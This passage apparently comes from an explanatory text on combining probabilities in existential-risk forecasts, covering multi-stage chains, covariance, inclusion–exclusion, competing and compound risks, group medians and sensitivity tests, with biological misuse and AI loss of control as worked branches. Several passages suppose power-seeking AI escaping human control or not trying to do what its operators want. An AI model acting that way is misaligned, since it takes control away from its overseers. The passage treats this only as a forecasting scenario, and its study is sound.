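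Both kinds of dependence probably occur in the biological branch. A team that can make an unusually dangerous pathogen is also more likely to succeed at the other stages of an attack, which raises the probabilities of the later steps, but the alarm caused by the first deaths lowers them. Nobody can tell from the unconditional rates which effect is larger, so a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step in the situation that the earlier steps would have created.

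### Multiplying figures for different events

Multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer if a probability is conditional on a different event from the one in the previous step, even if each probability is carefully estimated. This mismatch error is easy to make because people use "pandemic" and "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline implies if the yearly risk stays constant. For the conditional probability of extinction, she uses 4%, the previous section's figure for an attack that has already killed 800 million people. She multiplies the two and gets 0.8%.

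She has left out the chance that an epidemic with 100,000 deaths goes on to kill 800 million. On the same curve that gave the 4%, this chance is about 1.1%. The full calculation is

20% × 1.1% × 4% = 0.009%

Her first answer was about 90 times too high. She could also have matched the two events by raising the death toll in the entry event to 800 million, which would have cut the 20% to about 0.2%.

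Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to extinction doesn't automatically support the rest. They distinguish a civilisation-scale disaster from extinction because survivors may live in different places and adapt. A financial collapse or a regional war could be terrible without making extinction any more likely.

The simplest check is to write out the condition in full. If the entry event is "people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 2100", the second factor must be the probability of extinction given that event. The cause has to match as well as the death toll. The 20% includes accidents, so a conditional probability estimated for attackers who want to kill everybody would be too high.

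### The dispute over long chains

In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that Silver went wrong by not raising the probability at each stage to reflect Trump's survival of the earlier ones. Surviving five stages would have shown that Trump was stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth was probably well above 50%. With probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the product would have been 13%.

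Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his three complaints. First, people use unconditional probabilities, or they try to assume the earlier steps have happened but adjust too little. Second, they forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Third, they tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so anyone who lists enough steps can make any event look nearly impossible. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more steps.

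Yudkowsky's worst example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answers that each of his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps and that he knew of no serious alternative route. He also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. But he concedes that it's hard to imagine surprising events as if they had really happened, and that his first version included so many "other" categories that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure.

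He also points out that people routinely estimate conversion rates, such as the share of a website's visitors who end up buying something, by multiplying the rates for each step. These estimates are fairly accurate, which supports the method. But a business can measure each conditional probability by counting how many people reach a step and how many of them continue, whereas a forecaster of extinction has to imagine these probabilities.

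The opposing argument is that a short chain can hide how much has to go wrong. Carlsmith lists six conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI and multiplies their probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to get about 5%. He accepts that long lists may bias the answer, but warns that merging the steps risks "hiding conjunctiveness", or obscuring how many conditions all have to hold.

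As a check, Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three conditions and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence that the longer list didn't distort his estimate, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls 5% "much too low", and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. Neither the criticism nor the revision shows that the number of steps made the original estimate too low.

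Yudkowsky is right that dividing a step into smaller ones can bias an estimate downward. Suppose Ben gives a 50% chance that public health measures fail. Someone then asks him to divide that step into failures of surveillance, quarantine and border controls, all of which have to happen, and he gives each 50%. The product is 12.5%, although he has learned nothing new about epidemics. To match his first answer, he would have to give each about 79%.

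Ada can also check her 10% by working backwards. If an epidemic has to overcome four obstacles to end in extinction, her figure implies an average chance of about 56% that it overcomes each one. She must therefore believe that humanity's defences are more likely than not to fail at a typical obstacle, given that all the earlier ones have failed. Some people who would readily give 10% for the whole step would hesitate to accept that.

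The number of steps is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject an estimate. It is more useful to estimate the same chance both ways and look for the cause of any gap. In the comparison between the five-step estimate and Ord's 1 in 30, for example, the product will be too low if people give the last two steps the chances those steps would have in an ordinary epidemic.

Dividing a route into steps, however it is done, doesn't cover routes the forecaster hasn't thought of. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his six conditions. He calls the adjustment unprincipled, but adding nothing would mean assuming his list was complete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic remedy. One group keeps inventing detailed disaster scenarios, and another group, trained in insurance, estimates their probability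 and cost.

Missing routes and faulty reasoning matter most when the product is tiny, because a small doubt about the argument can then outweigh the product, as it did for Ben in the previous section. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies this point to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The chance of disaster is at least the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

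Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must then be below about 0.000015%. If there is even a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%.

### Ranges, medians and means

So far each step has had a single probability, but a forecaster may find it hard to choose between 5% and 15%. Monte Carlo simulation allows for this uncertainty. A computer picks a random value for each step from a range, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle result is the median, and the middle 90% form a 90% interval. Righetti used this method to get his interval of 0.02% to 1.4% for the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI.

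When the range is wide, the mean is usually well above the median. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.15%, 0.45% or 1.4%. The median is 0.15%, but the mean is 0.41%, because the highest value is much further from the median than the lowest is.

For a log-normal curve, the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on the width of the range. The spread, σ, is the natural logarithm of the top of a 90% interval divided by the bottom, all divided by 3.29. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. For Righetti's interval, σ is ln(70) / 3.29, or about 1.29, so the mean is about 2.3 times the median. For his AI scenario, with an interval of 0.15% to 12.75%, it is about 2.5 times the median.

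Someone who thought the five yearly rates above were equally likely should put the chance of an epidemic next year at their mean, 0.41%, because a single probability has to reflect both randomness and doubt about the underlying probability. Paté-Cornell distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty. A roll of a fair die involves only randomness, but if the die may be loaded, people are also unsure of the probabilities.

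Over a longer period, she should convert each rate to a probability and then average the probabilities. This gives about a 22% chance of at least one epidemic in 75 years, assuming one of the five rates is correct and stays constant. Converting the median rate gives only 11%, which is the figure for Righetti's model without AI in the earlier table. Converting the mean rate gives 27%, which is too high because some of the epidemics expected at the highest rate would be second or third ones, which don't raise the chance of at least one.

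However, two thirds of the 0.41% mean comes from the highest rate, so the result depends mostly on where the forecaster puts the top of the range, which is often a guess. The problem is worse for the previous section's range for the extinction conditional, 0.01% to 10%. If Ada treated that range as a 90% interval on a log-normal curve, the median would be 0.3% and the mean 2.9%. About a quarter of that mean comes from values above 100%, which are impossible for a probability. Capping them at 100% lowers the mean to 2.4%.

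### When the same doubt affects several steps

Nobody knows how capable AI will be in 2060, and its capability could change both of Ada's biological numbers. Suppose she thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, AI is only moderately useful to attackers. In the other, it helps more people cause epidemics and makes the epidemics deadlier.

| Future | Entry probability | Extinction conditional | Contribution |
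|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Stronger AI | 15% | 18% | 2.7% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 1.4% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1%, but the average contribution is 1.4%. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is the covariance, which measures how much the two numbers rise and fall together. The average of a product always equals the product of the averages plus the covariance.

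This is the same mistake as with the skilled attackers. Three quarters of the epidemics happen in the future with stronger AI, so an epidemic is evidence that AI is strong. The probability of extinction given an epidemic is therefore 75% × 18% + 25% × 2%, or 14%, and multiplying this by the 10% entry probability gives exactly 1.4%.

The branch's contribution to Ada's total stays at 1% because she chose her 10% by imagining that an epidemic had already happened and asking what kind of world that implied. If she had averaged over all possible futures instead, she would need to replace the 10% with 14%.

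Stronger AI could also improve vaccines faster than it helps attackers. Swapping the conditional probabilities in the table, so that extinction is less likely in the future with more epidemics, would make the average contribution 0.6% without changing the average of either input.

A simulation misses the correlation between steps if it picks each step's value independently. Half the time it would combine the entry probability from one future with the extinction conditional from the other, and the mean would be 1%. Picking the future first and then choosing the other values to match it fixes this. Carlsmith ran a rough simulation of his six conditions and noted that it missed some of the correlations.

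Uncertainty shared between steps also widens the range of the final estimate. Suppose a chain has four steps, each of which could be three times higher or lower than the forecaster's best guess. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 9 in each direction. If they all depend on the same unknown, none cancel out, and the factor is 81. For a product with a best guess of 0.1%, the range is about 0.01% to 0.9% with independent errors and about 0.001% to 8% with shared ones.

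## Combining the biological branch with the other routes

Forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps within a branch because all of the steps have to happen. Any one branch is enough to cause extinction, so the total estimate is the chance that at least one of them happens. A forecaster can easily forget this and multiply the branches too. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, or 3.3%. Multiplying the two gives 0.33%, which is the chance that both catastrophes happen if they are independent. The chance that at least one happens can't be lower than 10%.

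The rule for "at least one" is called inclusion–exclusion:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding the first two terms counts every future with both catastrophes twice, so the last term subtracts one of the counts. In the bus example, 30 of 100 mornings are wet, the bus is late on 22, and both happen on 15. It is therefore wet, the bus is late, or both on 30 + 22 − 15 = 37 mornings.

With three branches, the forecaster adds the three probabilities, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, and then adds back the probability of all three occurring together. The last step is needed because the first two add futures with all three catastrophes three times and subtract them three times, which leaves them out of the total.

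Nobody knows how large the overlap between Ord's two risks is, but it can't be less than zero or more than the smaller risk. So the total is at least the larger risk and at most the sum of the two.

| How the two risks are related | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every pandemic catastrophe is also an AI catastrophe | 3.3% | 10% |
| Independent | 0.33% | 13.0% |
| Never both | 0% | 13.3% |

The first row isn't far-fetched, at least in part, because it is unclear whether Ord's 10% already includes people misusing AI.

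Many people multiply the chances of survival instead, as in the previous section's formula for a stage with several routes. If p and q are the two risks, the total is

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If p is the chance of an AI catastrophe and q the chance of a pandemic catastrophe, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For Ord's figures this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.967, or 13.0%. Like simple addition, the formula makes an assumption about how much the two risks overlap. It expands to p + q − pq, so it sets the overlap at pq, which is right only if the risks are independent. To avoid this assumption, the forecaster would have to replace q with the chance of a pandemic catastrophe given that the AI catastrophe doesn't happen.

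We have good reasons to doubt that the routes are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competition between developers may weaken safeguards, that failures inside organisations may give more people access to dangerous systems, and that misuse may involve autonomous AI. They do not combine their pathways into one number because they have no measure of how much the pathways overlap.

As with yearly risks, addition is close enough when the numbers are small. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* gives the example of micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of death. People add them, and the error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The same is true of Ada's rows of 3.5%, 1% and 0.5%, which add up to 5%. Multiplying the survival chances gives a total risk of 4.94%.

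The number of branches she lists could matter more. Psychologists have found that people give an event a higher probability when its possible causes are spelled out. If Ben splits his 0.5% for "everything else" into five causes and gives each of them 0.2%, the row doubles to 1%, although he has learned nothing new. Splitting a route into smaller routes therefore tends to raise the total, unlike splitting a step into smaller steps, which tends to lower the product, as the previous section explained.

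### When the branches share a cause

Loss of control and biological misuse could both become more likely for the same reason, such as AI companies dropping their safeguards. Suppose safeguards fail in a fifth of futures, and that each branch then has a 30% chance of ending in extinction. In the other four fifths, each has a 2% chance. Suppose also that the two branches are independent within each kind of future.

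| Future | Chance of this future | Risk from each branch | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail | 20% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| Safeguards hold | 80% | 2% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| **Average over both** | | **7.6%** | **13.4%** | **1.8%** |
| Treating two risks of 7.6% as independent | | 7.6% | 14.6% | 0.6% |

Combining the two averages as if the risks were independent gives 14.6%, which is slightly too high. The chance of both catastrophes is three times what independence would imply, because both are concentrated in the futures where safeguards fail. That leaves more futures with no catastrophe.

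Paté-Cornell's warning that assuming independence understates risk fits systems with backups, which fail only if every part fails. A shared cause makes that more likely. Extinction needs only one branch to go wrong, so here a shared cause lowers the total for any given pair of averages. A forecaster who applied her warning here would raise the 14.6% when a shared cause should lower it.

One branch's risk can also be high when another's is low. In one possible future, AI is cheap and open to everybody but not very powerful, so misuse is the main danger. In another, a few companies guard extremely powerful systems, so the main danger is loss of control. Suppose the two futures are equally likely, and in each the main danger has a 15% risk and the other 0.2%. Each branch still averages 7.6%, but the total is now 15.2%, almost exactly the sum of the two branches.

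The total is therefore 13.4%, 14.6% or 15.2%, depending on how the biological branch is connected to the other routes. That range is narrow compared with the disagreements over the inputs. The shared cause matters more in two other ways.

Both routes depend on whether safeguards hold, and this shared dependence can distort the forecaster's inputs. If she pictures only the most likely future, in which safeguards hold, she will give each route 2% and get a total of 4%, less than a third of the correct 13.4%. The shared dependence also changes which remedy does the most good. Closing the biological route completely would lower the total to 7.6%, while making sure that safeguards hold would lower it to 4.0%, even with both routes open.

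### Extinction can happen only once

Humanity can go extinct only once, so "both" in the table has to mean that each route would have led to extinction if the other hadn't caused it first. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. It comes up in medicine because a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer.

A branch's risk can mean either the chance that its route would cause extinction if no other route existed, or the chance that it actually causes extinction. The difference is large when the risks are large. Suppose there are two independent causes, each with a 50% chance of causing extinction if it were the only one. Humanity escapes both in 25% of futures, so the total risk is 75%. In another 25%, either cause would have been enough, and the one that comes first is the actual cause. If each is equally likely to come first, each is the actual cause in 37.5%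 of futures, which is the 25% where only that cause would have led to extinction plus half of the 25% where either would.

Timing affects how the 75% total is divided between the two causes, but not the total itself. If the first cause always came earlier, it would account for 50 percentage points and the second for 25.

Removing one of the causes lowers the total from 75% to 50%, a fall of only 25 percentage points. Some of the people who escape the first cause die from the second. A single branch can therefore have three different figures attached to it:

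| | Each of two causes at 50% | Ord's engineered pandemics, next to a 10% AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if no other route existed | 50% | 3.3% |
| Chance of being the actual cause | 37.5% | 3.2% |
| Fall in the total if someone removes it | 25 points | 3.0 points |

(The second column also assumes the risks are independent and equally likely to come first.) Someone who says a risk "contributes" some amount to the total could mean any of these.

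The figures in the middle row always add up to the total, because whatever rule the forecaster uses assigns each extinction to one cause. Ada's branch contributions are of this kind, so she can add them. Closing the biological route would then lower her 5% to about 4.02% rather than 4%, because the people it saved would still face the other dangers, but she can safely ignore the difference.

She has to be more careful with her entry events, because an epidemic and a loss of control can both happen. Suppose they both happen in 2% of futures, and that she chose her extinction conditional of 10% by asking how often humanity dies out after such an epidemic, from whatever cause. Her first two rows might then hide this picture:

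| Situation | Chance | Chance of extinction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, with AI still under control | 8% | 3.75% | 0.3% |
| Loss of control, with no epidemic | 8% | 35% | 2.8% |
| Both | 2% | 35% | 0.7% |
| **Total** | | | **3.8%** |

The first and third rows add up to her 1% for biological misuse, and the second and third add up to her 3.5% for loss of control. Adding these totals gives 4.5%, which counts the third row's 0.7 points twice. In this example, most of her biological risk comes from futures where AI is out of control anyway.

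Splitting futures into cases that can't overlap, as this table does, reliably avoids the error, because the probabilities of such cases can be added even when the mechanisms behind them interact. Sienicki and Sienicki do something similar by separating futures that contain a specified catastrophe from those that don't. Ada could also keep her original rows, as long as her biological conditional covered only the extinctions that her rule assigns to that branch.

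### How one risk affects the value of removing another

If two extinction risks are independent and have probabilities p and q, removing the second lowers the total risk by q × (1 − p). The factor 1 − p is the chance that humanity survives the first risk, and removing the second helps only in that case.

| AI risk | Fall in the total if someone removes a pandemic risk of 3.3% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 points |
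| 10% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 0.3 points |

Removing a large AI risk therefore raises the value of removing the pandemic risk, from 0.3 points to 3.3 in the most extreme case. Ord discusses this in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, on how risks combine, and notes that it makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. His own estimates are low enough for this to apply, since a 10% AI risk reduces the value of preventing pandemics by only a tenth. For someone who agrees with Yampolskiy's 99.99%, preventing the pandemics would lower the total by about 0.0003 points. (It would still save everyone who would have died in them before the AI catastrophe, which the total doesn't record.)

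Overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each catastrophe, so the value of an improvement depends on the factor by which it raises one of those chances. This runs against most people's intuition. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of a world with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. The chance of surviving both is 4% × 40%, or 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes it 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 3.2%. The second improvement is eight times as large in percentage points, but it only doubles the chance of surviving one catastrophe, while the first more than doubles the chance of surviving the other.

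Elga and colleagues worked out how to divide a budget among several independent risks. For each risk, they divided the chance of surviving it by how much that chance rises per dollar. The risks with the lowest ratios should get the most money. They then asked 783 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks, over six rounds with different numbers. The participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that were cheaper to reduce, but paid too little attention to how likely humanity was to survive each one. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the problem to emphasise the chance of survival.

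The experiment used risks from 1% to 99%, but the effect is much weaker in the range where most extinction estimates lie. With Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding the AI catastrophe and a 96.7% chance of avoiding the pandemic one. A one-point cut in the AI risk is then worth about 7% more than a one-point cut in the pandemic risk, and it would matter far more which risk is easier to reduce.

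All of this assumes that the risks are independent. In the example with failing safeguards, closing the biological route lowered the total by 5.8 points; it would have lowered it by 7.0 if the risks had been independent. The reduction was smaller because the biological catastrophes it prevented were mostly in futures where AI was also likely to escape control.

### Risks that work together

The catastrophes considered so far could each cause extinction alone, but others might do so only in combination. The encyclopedia entry *Compound existential risk* defines the term as an existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events. It gives an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The collision could happen only because a terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert, and the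 resulting congestion meant planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, describes several ways for disasters to combine. A nuclear war might reduce the population, and a pandemic might then reduce it further. One event might make extinction possible when it otherwise wouldn't be, or extinction might need two events at once. *Combination existential risks* notes that extinctions of other animals very commonly have more than one cause, and rhinos, for example, are endangered by both poaching and habitat loss. This gives some reason to take compound risks seriously, but humans are far more numerous and widespread than rhinos, so Ada can't use the comparison to estimate how large the compound risk is.

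Deogin (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, uses such cases to criticise the practice of listing risks separately. In one example, a deadly pandemic spreads through international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which combines with climate change to cause famines around the world. Humanity dies out only because the pandemic and the famines occur together. Deogin asks which of them was the "direct" risk.

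When extinction takes both a pandemic and famines, there is no good way to decide which one caused it, but the total doesn't depend on that decision. Suppose the two coincide in 2% of futures, and half of those end in extinction. That adds one percentage point to the total, which the forecaster can put in a row of its own or assign to one branch by a stated rule. She can't assign each cause the amount by which preventing it would lower the total. Preventing either one would remove the full point, so the two amounts would add up to twice the actual risk. With competing risks, where either cause is enough by itself, the amounts add up to too little. If two independent causes each have a 50% chance of causing extinction, the total is 75%, but removing either one lowers it by only 25 points, so the two reductions add up to 50 points.

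Deogin also claims more broadly that the world is too interconnected for anyone to predict how disasters would cascade, so forecasts and simple causal chains miss much of the danger. This is harder to answer, because an extra row can add compound risks to the total, but the number in it will be an even rougher guess than the others. The talk doesn't offer a better way to estimate that number, and Deogin presents the talk as a conversation starter rather than a finished argument.

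One risk can also raise another without being part of the final catastrophe. *Compound existential risk* gives the example that climate change might increase tension between countries and so set off a race to build AI. Ord calls such things risk factors. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he estimates that war between great powers contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk this century. Ada shouldn't add a separate row for such a war. Her other rows already cover futures with and without one, so she would count the same extinctions twice.

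An epidemic can be a risk factor too. In 9% of Ada's futures, people use AI to help cause a large epidemic and humanity survives it. Governments might then be too weak to oversee AI, or too desperate for its help to insist on safeguards. Suppose loss of control leads to extinction in 7% of those futures, and in 3.2% of the futures without an epidemic. The average works out at her 3.5%:

9% × 7% + 90% × 3.2% = 3.5%

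If nobody ever caused such an epidemic, the loss-of-control row would fall to 3.2% and her total to 3.7%. Deleting the biological row lowers the total only to 4%. Epidemics therefore account for about 1.3 points of her total, and the biological branch includes only one of those points.

This works only if the epidemics cause the extra danger. The 7% might be higher than the 3.2% because powerful AI makes both epidemics and loss of control more likely, and then preventing the epidemics would not reduce the risk of loss of control. An epidemic could even lower that risk, if it disrupted the economy so badly that companies couldn't afford to build more powerful AI. Nobody seems to have good evidence on the size or direction of this effect, so Ada is probably right to leave it out of her main estimate and mention it separately.

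### Why a group's medians don't add up

Everything up to this point has been about one person's estimate. Published figures are often medians for a group, and these needn't add up even if every member's own figures do. Here are three invented forecasters who worry about different things:

| Forecaster | Loss of control | Biological misuse | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
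| Second | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Third | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 4% |
| **Median** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** | **6%** |
| **Mean** | **3.3%** | **2%** | **1.3%** | **6.7%** |

The branch medians add up to 1.5%, a quarter of the median total, because the median in each column doesn't reflect how high the one worried person's estimate is. The branch means do add up to the mean total, because averaging and adding give the same result in either order.

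The medians can also add up to more than the total. If three forecasters each gave 0% to a different branch and 3% to the other two, the median for every branch would be 3%. The medians would add up to 9%, although each forecaster's total was 6%.

The 2022 tournament has a gap of this kind. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, Grilo (2024) converted the participants' forecasts of extinction by 2100 into yearly risks. He left out forecasts of exactly zero, which he considered unreasonable.

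| Cause of extinction | Median yearly risk | Mean yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear war | 0.0013% | 0.021% |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.0001% | 0.008% |
| Sum of these three | 0.014% | 0.149% |
| Any cause, from a separate question | 0.0287% | 0.165% |

The three medians add up to about half of the median for any cause, while the three means add up to about 90% of the mean for any cause. Some of the gap must come from causes that aren't on the list, such as pathogens. Participants may also have been thinking of dangers that nobody asked about.

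However, pathogens can't explain much of the gap among the superforecasters, whose medians over the whole period were 0.38% for AI and 0.012% for pathogens. All participants' yearly median for nuclear war comes to 0.1% by 2100. Adding that gives a total of about 0.5%, compared with the superforecasters' median of 1% for any cause.

It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the other medians from the 1% and treat the remainder as the superforecasters' estimate of a missing branch, or to add the branch medians to get a total. We can't tell from the published medians how much of the remainder came from dangers outside the list and how much from disagreement over which danger was largest.

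Means can be added where medians generally can't, but a few extreme forecasts can dominate a mean. The mean yearly risk of extinction from any cause is almost six times the median. The highest forecast in Grilo's data is 4.04% a year, or about 96% by 2100, and it alone accounts for roughly a sixth of the mean across more than 150 forecasters.

A group that wants a median total should combine the branches separately for each member and take the median of the results. If it also wants to know how much of the risk is biological, it can calculate the biological share of each member's total and publish all the shares. In the invented group the shares are 5%, 83% and 12.5%, and the branch medians of 0.5% don't show this disagreement.

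## Measuring how far the biological assumption moves the total

If the biological route closed completely, Ada's total would fall from 5% to about 4%, and Ben's from 5% to 4.9%. Nobody expects that to happen, but a new laboratory trial could more plausibly lead them to revise one of their biological numbers, or somebody may convince them that a number is wrong by a factor of ten. They can gauge the effect on the total by calculating how much it changes per unit change in each input, what share of it comes from the biological branch, and how far it moves as one input runs over its plausible range. A branch can look trivial on one measure and important on another.

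### Change per unit, share and swing

Write q for the entry probability, e for the extinction conditional and R for what all the other branches contribute. If no case falls under two branches, the total is

T = q × e + R

A small increase in q raises T by e times as much, and a small increase in e raises T by q times as much. Ada puts both at 10%, so an extra percentage point on either adds 0.1 points to her total. Ben's extinction conditional (e) is only 1%, so an extra point on his entry probability (q) adds 0.01 points to his total, while an extra point on e adds 0.1.

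This comparison is a little unfair, because one point is a tenth of Ben's entry probability but would double his conditional. Proportional changes are easier to compare. If Ben raises either number by a tenth, his branch contribution also rises by a tenth, and his total rises by a tenth of the branch's share:

share = q × e / T

Biological misuse contributes 0.1 percentage points to Ben's total of 5%, which is a 2% share. Raising either of the numbers he multiplied to get that 0.1% by a tenth therefore takes his total from 5% to 5.01%. Ada's share is 20%, so the same change takes her total from 5% to 5.1%.

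An input's swing is the total with that input at the top of its plausible range minus the total with it at the bottom. For the conditional, the swing is q × (highest e − lowest e). The table uses the earlier range of 0.01% to 10% for the conditional and a range of 10% to 68% for the entry probability. Ada and Ben both chose 10% for the entry probability, and 68% is the highest of the 75-year figures in the section on AI-assisted epidemics.

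| Measure | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Added by one more point of entry probability | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Added by one more point of extinction conditional | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Biological share of the total | 20% | 2% |
| Swing from the extinction conditional | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Swing from the entry probability | 5.8 points | 0.58 points |

Ada's total depends mostly on the entry probability, and Ben's depends mostly on the conditional. If each had a month for research, they should therefore study different things, even though they disagree about only one number in the branch. Ada's conditional is already at the top of its range, so it can only fall, and its high value makes her total more sensitive to changes in the number of epidemics.

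Changing one input at a time also doesn't show the effect of both being wrong. Raising only Ben's conditional to 10% would add 0.9 points to his total, and raising only his entry probability to 68% would add 0.58 points. Raising both would add 6.7 points, far more than the sum of the separate increases, because he multiplies the two numbers.

If the branches are independent, the total becomes R + q × e × (1 − R), so every change and swing in the table is multiplied by 1 − R. For Ada, this factor is 0.96, so her largest swing falls from 5.8 points to 5.6.

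### Three published totals

The same tests work on published figures. The next table doubles the pathogen figure in three sets of published figures and leaves the rest unchanged. The pathogen figures come from Williams's comparison, and the totals come from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Set | Pathogens | All causes | Pathogens' share | Added by doubling, if exclusive | Added by doubling, if independent |
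|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.012% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.012 points | 0.012 points |
| Tournament experts | 1.01% | 6% | 17% | 1.0 points | 0.96 points |
| Ord | 3.3% | 17% | 20% | 3.3 points | 2.9 points |

If the risk from pathogens were twice what the superforecasters estimated, their total would still round to 1%. The same error in Ord's estimate would raise his total from one in six to one in five.

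None of these figures is the share of AI risk that comes from biological misuse. The pathogen figures include epidemics in which AI played no part, and the superforecasters' 0.012% includes about 0.002% for natural pathogens. The totals include nuclear war and asteroids. If we count only AI and engineered pathogens, and assume that AI is involved in every engineered epidemic, the biological share rises to about 2.6% for the superforecasters and 25% for Ord. These are upper limits, since some perpetrators would cause an epidemic without AI.

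The 17% in the experts' row also combines answers from two different groups, so it may not describe anybody's beliefs. The 1.01% is the median of seven biorisk experts, while the 6% is the median of experts in all the tournament's subjects. If the seven had a median total of 3%, pathogens would make up a third of it, and if they had a median total of 12%, about a twelfth.

Doubling one figure while holding the rest fixed is also slightly artificial. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risk too. A real forecaster whose pathogen figure was twice as high would probably have a higher total for other reasons too. Hadshar notes that the tournament asked for the total in a separate question, so a participant who revised a pathogen forecast might not have changed the total at all.

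A factor of two is a mild test anyway, when the published pathogen figures differ by a factor of 280. A harsher test is to put the lowest and highest of them into each set:

| Set | Total with pathogens at 0.012% | Total with pathogens at 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Tournament experts | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Ord | 13.3% | 16.7% |

This treats the branches as exclusive and ignores Ord's broader endpoint. The swing is 3.3 points in every row, but it more than quadruples the superforecasters' total, which barely moved when their pathogen figure doubled, and changes Ord's by a quarter. When the branch is a small share of the total, small errors in it don't matter, but an error by a factor of a hundred could still change the total substantially.

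The biological assumption can be compared with another in the same set, the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI). After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as AI able to replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, up from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. The comparison is loose because the follow-up question didn't give the same definition of extinction. Still, the rise of nearly 0.8 percentage points is about 65 times their whole pathogen figure. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%, a rise about four times the size of the biorisk experts' pathogen figure. Going by these numbers, the arrival date of AGI matters much more to both groups' estimates than anything about pathogens.

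### The 2023 contest model

Ada builds her total by adding branches. Some forecasters instead start with the chance of any AI-related catastrophe and divide it among causes. Each cause gets a branch weight, which is its share of that chance, and the weights must add up to 100%.

A 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. One entry used two forecasts from Metaculus: a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that such a fall, if it happened, would be due to AI. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The entrants divided this by 65%, a low estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and got 26%.

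They then split the 26% among 16 scenarios using four questions: whether competition to build AI is intense or mild, whether AI goes from human level to far beyond it quickly or slowly, whether one system or several become dominant, and whether the systems try to do what their operators want. One scenario has intense competition (60%), a fast transition (50%), several dominant systems (40%) and systems that don't try to do what their operators want (80%). Multiplying these gives it 9.6% of all catastrophes.

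For each scenario, the entrants estimated how often the catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often humanity would never recover. Adding up the scenarios gives this result:

| | Loss of control | Other AI-related routes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch weight | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Chance of no recovery, given catastrophe | 63% | 36% | 45% |
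| Chance of existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |

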